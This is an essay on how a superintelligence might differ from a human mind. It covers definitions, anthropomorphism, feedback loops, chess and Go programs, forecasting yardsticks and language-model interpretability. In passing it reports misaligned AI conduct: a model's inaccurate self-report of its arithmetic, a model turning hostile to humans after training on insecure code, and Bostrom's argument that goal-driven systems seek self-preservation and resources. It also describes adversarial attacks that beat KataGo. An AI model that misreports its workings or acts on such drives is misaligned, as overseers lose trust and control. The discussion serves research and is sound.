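# How unlike a human mind a superintelligence could be, and whether it could be built from coupled automation

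## What superintelligence means, and the ways an AI can be unlike a human

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a hypothetical system that would far exceed humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In forecasts and fiction, it is mostly pictured as a single mind that thinks, wants and plans somewhat like a person, only better. It can also be pictured as a large collection of narrow programs, each good at one job, that feed their outputs into one another while other software starts, stops and repairs them. Automated trading and the running of large computer networks already look a little like this. How far a real superintelligence could depart from a humanlike mind, and how closely it could resemble such a collection of programs, depends partly on how the term is defined.

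### Two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book). The definition clearly requires breadth, and the word "intellect" adds a less obvious condition.

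Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it would be conscious. It could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. But he ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do much worse than one person in many fields. His example was that you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom added that such bodies are not integrated enough to count as intellects at all.

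The conversation example is dated. A firm could connect a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) to its records and staff, and anyone could then talk to "the firm" in real time. It is hard to say whether this would make the firm an intellect or only make it better at answering enquiries, and the definition does not settle the question. Having many parts does not in itself disqualify a firm. The 2014 book has a category of collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects, so the objection to companies must concern how well their parts work together.

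Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, set a stricter test in *From AGI to ASI*. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The ASI must reliably do better in about a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work in a single year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited tools could in principle build an ASI and give it the problem.

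Nobody could run this test, and Genewein and colleagues use it to illustrate where the threshold lies. It leaves a wide gap above AGI. A system that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall in that gap, and they do not give it a name.

Both definitions exclude narrow systems, which can perform only one kind of task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a grid by Morris and colleagues with performance on one axis and generality on the other. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are classed as superhuman narrow AI. ASI is in the general column, marked "not yet achieved". A trading system that beat every human trader would belong with Stockfish. Getting better at trading would not make it more general, because it still could not diagnose an illness or design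 a bridge.

So an arrangement of narrow parts can count as superintelligent only if the whole is broad. It would need enough different parts, and some way of applying the right ones to a task that none of them handles alone. Whether the result must also be "one mind" depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues say that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they chose a demanding threshold partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. Their definition requires only performance, whereas under Bostrom's, someone could accept that the arrangement outperforms everybody and still deny that it is an intellect.

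### Six questions about human-likeness

Anthropomorphism means explaining or predicting something nonhuman by assuming it has human traits. Bostrom called it a "most fecund source of misconceptions" about superintelligence. It misleads partly because a system can be human-like in some respects but not others. There are at least six such respects: inner workings, profile of abilities, goals, individuality, ability to report on itself, and speed.

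For inner workings, the question is whether the system gets its answers the way a person does. Ask Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which month comes six months after August, and it answers February. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of such models, traced how. The network converts August to 8, adds 6, and converts 14 back to February. It holds each number as a set of positions on circles, where each circle tracks the remainder after division by some fixed number. Then it does a separate small sum on each circle:

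- Dividing by 2, both 8 and 6 leave 0, so the sum leaves 0.
- Dividing by 5, they leave 3 and 1, so the sum leaves 4.
- Dividing by 10, they leave 8 and 6, which make 14, so the sum leaves 4.

A larger circle, which represents the remainder after division by 100, locates the sum roughly, and the small circles help distinguish it from nearby numbers. A child would get the same answer by a different method. The researchers tested their explanation by altering the circles and watching the month change, but they had to push the values far beyond their natural size, and they call the explanation incomplete. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a related scheme in three mid-sized language models, with numbers arranged along helices, so this is probably not a quirk of Llama.

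A system's profile of abilities describes which tasks it does well and how evenly. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the standard example of an extremely uneven profile. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else, where "competent" means better than half of people. A human Go champion can also read a contract and calm a child. Broad systems can be uneven too. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are, and they warn that abilities may stay uneven relative to the human level as systems improve.

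Goals can vary independently of ability, at least in principle. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. His earlier paper has the well-known example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and a gentler example of one whose top goal is to serve a particular person and which has no desire to be free. He notes there that humans have competing drives and may have no top goal. The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely developers are to produce them. It also assumes that the system has a goal, which is not obvious for a stock market or a heating network.

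Individuality covers how many AIs there are, where each one is and where it ends. A human is one person in one body, but engineers can copy an AI together with its memory, pause it, restore it from a backup, or spread it over several machines. If a company runs a million copies of one language model, it seems defensible to say that there is one AI or that there are a million. Genewein and colleagues sketch two kinds of ASI society. One consists of huge collectives of near-identical instances that continuously share what they learn. The other consists of diverse specialists and generalists that organise themselves through something like a market. Bostrom thought it might instead be more efficient to put all the computing power into a single intellect.

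AI systems also differ in whether they can correctly report what they are doing and why. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, by now an old model. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two paths in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly, and combines them to get 95. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. This is one example, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. People also have poor access to the workings of their own brains, so a wrong self-report does not in itself make an AI unlike a human. A thermostat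 is less like a person in this respect than Haiku is, because it reports nothing about itself.

An AI can differ from a human in speed, but how much depends on the task being timed. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models take in several books in seconds, and that operators can pause a program for as long as they like and then resume it. Bostrom's 2014 book compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor running at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. We can't infer much from that ratio about how long a whole task takes, because a cycle and a thought are different things. One system can also react and deliberate at very different speeds. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, gives the example of a large shop that stops someone from taking a packet of chewing gum. The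 shop reacts as fast as a person would, but only because of procedures that put an employee in the right place, which it may have spent months or years setting up.

A system can resemble a human on some of these questions and differ on others. An upload, Bostrom's term for a scan of a particular brain that runs as software, would match a person in its inner workings, its goals and its reports about itself. On fast hardware, though, it would be much faster than a person, and it could exist in many copies. Haiku adds numbers in an unfamiliar way, but when it explains how, it describes the method taught in school. Evidence on one question is therefore weak evidence on the others. For example, fluent talk about reasons does not show that a system reasons that way, or that it has human goals.

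### Components, loops and planes

Describing a system made of many automated parts requires a few engineering terms. The first is a feedback loop, an arrangement in which a system's output changes its own later input. A thermostat is part of such a loop. Its owner chooses a temperature, called the set point. The thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heater changes the room's temperature, which changes the thermostat's next measurement. Engineers call feedback negative when it pushes the system back towards the set point, as it does here.

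Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw complicated feedback systems as a break with older technology. As *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts, exact mathematics could predict the older machines fairly well, while complicated feedback systems can escape the control of trained operators. Wiener also asked what a game-playing machine would need to beat its own designer. On this account, it needs a knowable set of legal moves, a clear way of scoring them, and the ability to adjust its play towards a higher score, but it does not need anything like a human mind.

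Suppose an office tower has 300 rooms with a thermostat in each. Each thermostat is a component, meaning one automated part of a larger system, with its own input (a temperature), output (a valve position) and measure of success (the gap from the set point). The thermostats, valves, pumps and boilers form the data plane, the parts that do the system's work, which here is delivering heat. A building-management program forms the control plane, which directs the other parts but delivers no heat itself. It lowers the set points at night, starts a second boiler on a cold morning, and switches to a spare pump when the main one fails. The program also has its own feedback loop, in which it reads the state of the building, changes the settings and reads the state again.

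A coupling is a link through which one component's behavior changes another's inputs or behavior. The tower's designers added some couplings on purpose, such as the line from the management program to the boilers. Others arise without being designed. A warm office heats the one next door through the wall, and every valve that opens leaves less hot water for the other rooms.

Unplanned couplings like these can make components that work well alone fail together. Suppose a controller can both heat and cool a room, and let the error be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm. At each step the controller subtracts 1.2 times the error from the temperature. This overshoots a little, so an error of 10 becomes 10 − 12 = −2, and the room is now 2 degrees too cold. The next correction brings the error to 0.4. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the temperature soon settles.

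Next, someone installs a second, identical controller in the same room. Neither receives any signal about the other. Both read an error of 10 degrees and both remove 12, so the error becomes 10 − 24 = −14. Each then adds 16.8 degrees, and the error becomes 19.6. Each step now multiplies the error by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the swings keep growing.

| Step | Error with one controller | Error with two controllers |
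|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 |

If *n* such controllers each remove *g* times the error at every step, together they multiply the error by 1 − *ng*. The error shrinks only if *ng* is between 0 and 2. With *g* = 1.2, one controller is stable, but two are unstable because *ng* is 2.4.

The calculation assumes that both controllers act at the same moment and with unlimited power. Real equipment would reach its maximum output and then swing between full heating and full cooling. Yet nothing in the room is faulty. An engineer who tested either controller alone would pass it, and one who looked for a bad connection between them would find none, because they are coupled through the room. Data centres and stock markets have had much larger failures in which automatic responses that were each reasonable alone combined to make matters worse.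 Someone who saw only the temperature record and assumed a single mind behind it might well conclude that this mind wanted the room to be unbearable, even though both controllers had been steering towards zero error the whole time.

Cutting each controller's correction to 0.6 times the error fixes the problem, because it brings the total back to 1.2 and makes the pair behave exactly like the original single controller. A control plane could make that change automatically if it had the information that both controllers act on the same room.

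## How assuming a human-like mind has misled AI forecasts

Anyone who plays chess at world level can also hold a conversation, wants various things out of life, and is one person in one place. Forecasters have often expected machines to combine these traits too. That expectation requires four separate inferences: that abilities arrive together as they do in people, that intelligence is a single scale with humans at a particular point on it, that a very capable system will have human motives, and that a superintelligence will be a single identifiable individual. Board games offer the best test of the first inference, because everyone can agree on who won. The other three rest mostly on argument.

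### Chess without poetry

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person, so it might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He labelled this speculation, and it was a reasonable guess in 1979, because strong human players do seem to rely on abilities that they use elsewhere, such as abstraction.

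IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), it used an evaluation function written by people to score any position, and alpha-beta search to work through moves and replies and find the move that led to the best score. Alpha-beta saves computation by dropping a move as soon as one reply makes it worse than a move already examined. If move A guarantees a score of 3 and the first reply to move B brings the score down to 1, the program can skip every other reply to B. None of this gives the program any ability outside chess.

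Kasparov beat Deep Blue in an earlier match in 1996, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved even then. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer "What is checkmate?" Davis also thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and working out where the program was weak. That advantage lasted about a year in chess. Davis had allowed for this possibility but held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. That may be true, but it is a different claim from Hofstadter's prediction about chess.

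Hofstadter later dismissed Deep Blue's victory, saying in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that its play teaches us nothing about how people play chess. This seems right, and it also explains why his forecast failed. If Deep Blue's method is unrelated to Kasparov's, we can't use Kasparov's other abilities to predict Deep Blue's.

Later chess programs became much stronger without becoming broader. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Stockfish's developers now train its neural networks on over 100 billion chess positions, but the program still only plays chess. Programs that can discuss poetry came from separate research on language.

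Chess suits narrow programs unusually well. It meets Wiener's conditions for a machine that can beat its designer, since the legal moves are knowable and the scoring is clear. Running a company or planning a clinical trial may require broad ability, but forecasters can't infer this just from the fact that the people who do these jobs have it.

### A gap in superhuman Go

Abilities that go together in people don't always go together in AI, even within one game. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But it often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board that Go teachers show to beginners.

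Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for gaps of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches ahead before each move, and its users measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The researchers trained another program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. As the adversary's win rate rose, the researchers had it play stronger versions of KataGo.

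Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the ordinary version at 4,096 visits, which they estimate is much stronger than the best humans, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

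The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The same researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would almost never leave a human professional losing.

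In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research, KataGo's developer attributed the weakness to training data. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, and what its network learns from other capturing races doesn't carry over well enough. A person who can count the free points around an ordinary group of stones can also count them around a ring, but in KataGo these are apparently separate abilities.

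The contest was not quite fair to KataGo, because the copy was frozen and could not learn between games. A human professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably not lose another. But a forecaster who knew only that KataGo was superhuman might have assumed that it could also learn from a single defeat, as humans do.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions, which stopped the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence by training new adversaries. They also tried alternating attack and retraining for nine rounds.

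| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | A "gift" of two stones, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A long ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring with a small group inside it | 65,536 | 42% |

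The researchers also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates that program just below superhuman, and the ring attacks beat it too. The defences still helped somewhat. Attackers generally won less often when the defended programs searched more, and beating the retrained program when it searched heavily took more computation than beating the original.

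These experiments are two to four years old. In July 2026 KataGo had its first official release with transformer networks, which are stronger than the earlier ones. Apparently no one has published attacks on them yet, so it is unclear whether they have the same weakness. Research on simpler games suggests one way such weaknesses survive training. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes AlphaZero-style programs playing Connect Four and Chomp, where the researchers could compare play with a perfect solver. Sometimes the player to move won from a losing position because its opponent, the same program, missed the winning line. Self-play can therefore reward a mistake when both sides have the same blind spot. The study used only three training runs and a limited sample of positions.

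### The ladder

The Go results are also hard to reconcile with the idea of intelligence as a ladder. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals, yet most amateurs beat the adversary. Even within a single game, these players can't be ranked so that each one beats everyone below.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues more broadly against ranking minds on a ladder in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He thinks of intelligence as many separate abilities in different mixtures, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. People tend to picture intelligence like loudness, he writes, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end, and machines beyond it. But nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla this way, and a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns,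 which no human could do.

The conclusion goes further than the argument. Suppose we score minds from 0 to 10 on memory, planning and arithmetic:

- A person scores 5, 5 and 5.
- One AI scores 9, 2 and 10.
- Another AI scores 8, 7 and 10.

Whether the AI with a 2 for planning is smarter than the person depends on how much weight we give each ability. The other AI is ahead of the person under any weighting. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others can't. The definitions of superintelligence describe a system that is ahead on virtually everything, so they make sense even if no single scale ranks every mind.

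Kelly's argument also requires that no system could be ahead on everything. He reasons that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists. This is a good reason to doubt that one compact program will be best at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large system could be, because a large system could contain the specialists and send each task to the right one. Kelly himself says that machines as a class outdo human bodies, although no single machine does. His list of possible minds includes "a global supermind composed of millions of dumb minds in concert".

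Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, also thinks that people misuse the ladder, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he accepts the ladder but objects to where people place minds on it. We put the village idiot near the bottom and Einstein near the top, when on a ladder that included mice they would be almost side by side. An AI could therefore seem stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range very quickly. This is possible, but the comparison alone doesn't show how fast a real system would climb. A single ladder also works less well for uneven systems, which may pass humans at arithmetic decades before they pass them at planning.

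### Motives, and why the same premise alarms some people and reassures others

Yudkowsky's 2008 paper also has the best-known argument against expecting human motives. We predict other people by using our own minds as a model, which works because humans share an evolved brain design. An AI lacks that evolutionary history, and humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds. So we have no general reason to expect an AI to feel gratitude, boredom or a desire for revenge. His example is old magazine covers that show a monster from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and drew the monster as if it would too.

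The argument so far is neither alarming nor reassuring, because it rules out assuming human cruelty and ambition as well as human kindness. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are alarmed because they add another premise, that a superintelligence would strongly pursue some goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows nearly any goal. Such a system could be dangerous without malice. Bostrom argues in the same 2012 paper that many different goals would give it reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost anything.

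The weakest part of the argument is the step from possible minds to likely ones. Car factories reliably make cars, even though most possible arrangements of steel and rubber are not cars. Developers likewise choose from a small region of the space of possible minds, and language models may end up more like us than the average possible mind because they learn from human writing. The premise about goals also needs separate evidence.

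In his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist who has worked on robotics, builds on the philosopher Aaron Sloman's idea of a space of possible minds. He places beings on two axes, one for how human-like their behaviour is and one for their capacity for consciousness. The title refers to beings that are highly conscious and behave nothing like us. Neither axis measures capability, so a very capable system could be low on both, and its position alone wouldn't tell us whether it would be dangerous.

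In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao starts from the same suspicion of human analogies and concludes that special fears of AI are nonsense. He objects to giving AI "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves and understand poorly, such as intentionality or general intelligence. He thinks people first pick a measurable piece of intelligence, such as how many moves ahead a Go program looks, and extend the trend. They then treat this as growth in intelligence as a whole, assume that sentience and intentions are growing with it, and end up imagining a coherent being to fear. Rao offers a printed bus timetable as a counterexample, since it is arguably a thousand moves ahead of its reader.

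Chess and Go support this part of his case, because programs that became very strong at one measurable task gained very little other ability. He is less convincing when he says that talk of a superintelligence makes sense only if the system has experiences of its own. He thinks having experiences requires something like a body and a place in the world, which a model trained on internet text lacks. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it experienced anything, and what a system does to people doesn't depend on whether it has experiences.

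Rao accepts that trading algorithms might lose billions and calls this a normal engineering risk, but that label puts no limit on how large the risk can get. One reader agreed with most of his conclusions but objected that a monster made of our own fears could also be a real danger.

Kelly bases his reassurance on a separate argument, that thinking alone can't cure cancer or produce fusion power because both need experiments, which take time. This argument holds for any kind of mind, so it doesn't depend on what he says about the ladder. The need for experiments limits how quickly a superintelligence could achieve some things, but it doesn't determine whether one would be safe.

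### One individual, and the habit of seeing one

Hofstadter's imaginary chess player was a single character with moods, and most forecasts still describe a single "it" that arrives on some date. The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued for picturing a set of services instead. That is hard partly because people see characters very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched simple shapes move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One proposed explanation is that mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than the reverse. Verbs such as "says" may add to the effect by suggesting that their subject is a speaker with intentions.

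Experts have the habit too, at least in print. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured it in over 200,000 abstracts of computer science papers. For each sentence about a system or model, they masked its name and used a language model to estimate how likely a human pronoun ("he", "she") was to fill the gap, compared with "it". The score is

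log (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun),

so a positive score means that the sentence reads as if it were about a person. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. The share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models.

This measures wording, and the result depends on the length of the abstract. If each sentence independently had a 6% chance of scoring above zero, 39% of eight-sentence abstracts would count, and 46% of ten-sentence ones, so slightly longer abstracts could produce a similar rise. Human analogies can also be useful. Ibrahim and Cheng credit them with productive ideas, such as prompting a model to work through a problem step by step, and object mainly to relying on them by default.

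Researchers can also read too much into what they find inside a model. Some reported that the language model Llama 2 contained something like a map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues then recovered a rough map from a small neural network they had never trained, as described in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024). They fed the network noisy coordinates of places mixed with random numbers and fitted a simple formula to its internal values. A recoverable map is therefore not in itself a sign of humanlike understanding. But the coordinates were already in the network's input, whereas Llama 2 received only place names, so the two maps may have quite different explanations.

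### Human yardsticks in forecasting questions

Assumptions about human-likeness can also affect how forecasting questions are worded. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a system must be "unified", meaning integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning or report its progress in words. The stated purpose is to exclude a cobbled-together set of subsystems, each specialised for one of the required tests. This is reasonable, because otherwise a developer could pass by bundling four unrelated programs.

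The rule also makes it hard to classify a broad system of coupled narrow parts, even one that outperformed people at everything. Adding a language model to describe the system's work might satisfy the rule's wording without changing the machinery behind it. The description might also be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a fluent but incorrect explanation of how it did addition.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, counts a system as AGI only if it does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that far surpassed professionals in all such occupations except school counselling would not count, so forecasters asked whether AGI had arrived could correctly answer "not yet" after most office work had changed. Occupations are also bundles of tasks that suit human workers. Hospitals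 employ radiologists because one person can learn to read scans, advise surgeons and train juniors, but software developers don't need to build one system that does all three.

Kelly wrote that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals. Work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is now an obvious answer to him. As *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains, METR's staff estimate how long various tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person, then fit a curve to a model's success rate to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length has been doubling every few months, though it is not a measure of intelligence in general.

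Yardsticks like these arguably measure usefulness and assume nothing about psychology. An employer wants to know whether a system can do a four-hour job, and can test that without knowing how the system thinks. Alan Turing made a similar move in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of performance. This defense mostly works for METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus's requirement that the system be unified is harder to defend this way, because it concerns how the system is put together as well as what it can do.

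A system with "a four-hour time horizon" may not be able to work alone for four hours with an employee's common sense about when to stop and ask, just as KataGo could be strong at Go and still fail to notice a ring of stones. Readers can still misinterpret the figure by imagining such an employee. Some work also has no human time to compare with. No person could adjust 300 thermostats every second, for example, so a system could become far better at such work without changing METR's figure.

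## Language models: human-like conduct from machinery unlike a brain

Language models give good reason to expect a human-like superintelligence, while chess and Go programs give little. Language models can discuss both poetry and chess, and developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Users can change how they behave by describing a character for them to play. If the leading systems of 2026 already act like people, and their successors come from the same kind of training, a superintelligence built this way might also act like a person.

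Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default result of this training, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way. This claim is about behaviour, and the evidence on whether the models' inner workings are human-like is more mixed.

### How training produces a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a theory of where the human-like conduct comes from. They work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

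In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Doing this well requires more than grammar. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To predict what David writes, the network needs some representation of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know. Because the training text contains a huge number of real and fictional people, the network learns to imitate a huge range of characters.

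A pretrained network has no fixed character. It writes a likely continuation of whatever text it is given, whether that is half a recipe or a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, where it continues the assistant's part. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the network so that the assistant more often gives replies they like. Marks and colleagues propose that this mostly refines which character the assistant is, and that each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

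The strictest version of the idea treats training as an update by Bayes' rule. Take two possible characters, a careful programmer and a saboteur, and let the odds at the start be 99 to 1 in favour of the programmer. Suppose the saboteur is ten times as likely to slip a security hole into a program when the user hasn't asked for one. Each training example with an unrequested hole then multiplies the odds on the saboteur by 10, so after *n* examples they are

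10ⁿ ÷ 99.

After two examples the two characters are about equally likely, and after four the odds are about 101 to 1 in favor of the saboteur. If the user asks for the security hole, perhaps for a lesson, both characters would write it, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change.

These numbers are invented, but real experiments have had similar results. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and its responses in conversations unrelated to code began to express a desire to harm humans. The broader change did not appear when other researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the same kind of training example. Training on archaic bird names led another model to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

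Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside language models that tracks how assistant-like the model's current character is. The pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the eventual assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Developers can therefore partly shape an AI's character by choosing how its pretraining text describes AIs.

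Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version goes too far, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for planning to poison a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pretrained network typically stays near 50% for each. Text prediction alone gives no reason to favour heads, so post-training had apparently made the assistant's preferences affect text outside the assistant's own lines.

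### A workspace for words

Human-like conduct could still come from machinery with nothing in common with a brain. One way to check is to look in a language model for a structure that neuroscientists think brains have. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where the other processes can use them. A person can report these items, hold them in mind and reason with them. For example, someone planning a dinner can say which ingredients they are considering, but not how they are keeping their balance.

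Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the activation, and the final activation determines the next token. The researchers measured how a tiny change to an activation partway through would affect what the model goes on to say. For layer ℓ they computed

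J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts, which removes effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and converting the result to words as the last layer would, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. Their "J-space" is the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can account for.

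To test whether the model uses the words the lens lists, the researchers edited its activations. They gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the edit changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to match the substitute 70% of the time.

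Another experiment separated the workspace from the rest of the network. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish must use information that the edit did not reach, much as people follow rules of grammar that they can't state.

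The J-space also has several structural features that the theory predicts for a workspace:

- **It has a limited place and capacity.** It works this way only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, and explains at most a tenth of the variation in activations. When the model reads a long list of unrelated words, only about six are present at once.
- **Many parts of the network can use it.** In the middle layers, the next processing block amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.
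- **Entry is fairly abrupt.** The researchers fed in blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from the start of the workspace the activation settled on one country or the other.

The last result came about partly because Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, had asked for a test of this kind in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers. They call the discovery a landmark, but also list large differences between a language model and a brain. Loops of neurons can sustain a thought without new input, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once, in one direction. To continue for longer, it must write a token and read it back. It also lacks a body and an enduring memory of past events.

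Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space already exists after pretraining, before the network has the assistant's point of view. They gave the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. While processing the message, the post-trained version had "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, while the pretrained version had "pain" and "feels". In people, conscious access and a sense of self are hard to separate, but developers seem to add something like a sense of self to a system that already has something like conscious access.

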